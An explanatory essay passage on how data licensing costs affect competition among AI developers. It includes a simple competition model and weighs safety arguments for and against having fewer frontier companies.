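Chips also come from very few factories, and only one Dutch company makes the machines needed for the most advanced ones. Text comes from millions of people, and a developer can usually replace one writer with another. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs for a given model, but it still needs chips to run experiments and serve customers. A chip shortage can also hold back synthetic data and reinforcement learning, which are substitutes for text, because both take a lot of computing.

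### Fewer developers, and what that means for safety

In countries where developers have to pay, the cost favours large firms. Peukert explains that negotiating, checking and processing a big licence takes specialist staff and a lot of capital, whatever the size of the buyer. Large publishers also gain because, unlike freelance writers, they can bargain directly with AI companies. Archives lose value as the world changes, so a small firm can't rely on a single purchase forever.

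In a simple model of competition, development costs limit the number of companies at the frontier. Suppose that when n companies compete, each earns $40 billion/(n + 1)² before paying for development, and that companies enter as long as they can cover that cost.

| Cost of developing a leading model | Number of companies that can survive |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 5 |
| $1.05 billion (licences add 5 percent) | 5 |
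| $2 billion (licences double the cost) | 3 |

At today's prices, licences are closer to the second row than the third. They probably won't reduce the number of companies at the frontier, where the cost of computing already keeps most competitors out. They are more likely to stop start-ups, university groups and specialised firms from training smaller models from scratch. Some of these could build on open-weight models instead, but they would then depend on a few large suppliers.

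Some people would welcome a smaller industry. A regulator can inspect three companies more thoroughly than thirty, and three companies can more easily agree to delay a risky release. With fewer rivals close behind, each may also feel less pressure to cut short its safety tests. Chip controls rely on similar reasoning, since a few owners of huge data centres are easier to watch than everyone with a computer.

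Others worry more about concentrated power. If three companies control the most capable systems, their managers can influence elections, markets and the regulator that is supposed to inspect them. A flaw in one company's training method would affect a large part of the economy. Fewer independent researchers would have their own models, which matters because several of the best experiments on filtering hazardous data came from small groups that trained models from scratch.

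Data costs are a poor way to get the benefits of a smaller industry, even if the first argument is convincing. They mostly remove developers far from the frontier, and they spare companies that use pirated books or are beyond the reach of the courts. The firms that drop out are the ones that obey the law but can't afford the data, and a regulator would have had the least trouble with them. A government that wants fewer developers of dangerous models could require a permit to train one, which would apply to rich and poor companies alike.

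Paying creators doesn't have to shrink the industry. The statutory licence that Peukert favours would give every developer access to the same material on the same terms, with the largest firms paying the largest share. This would keep more small developers in business, which would suit people who fear concentrated power but not those who want fewer companies to monitor.
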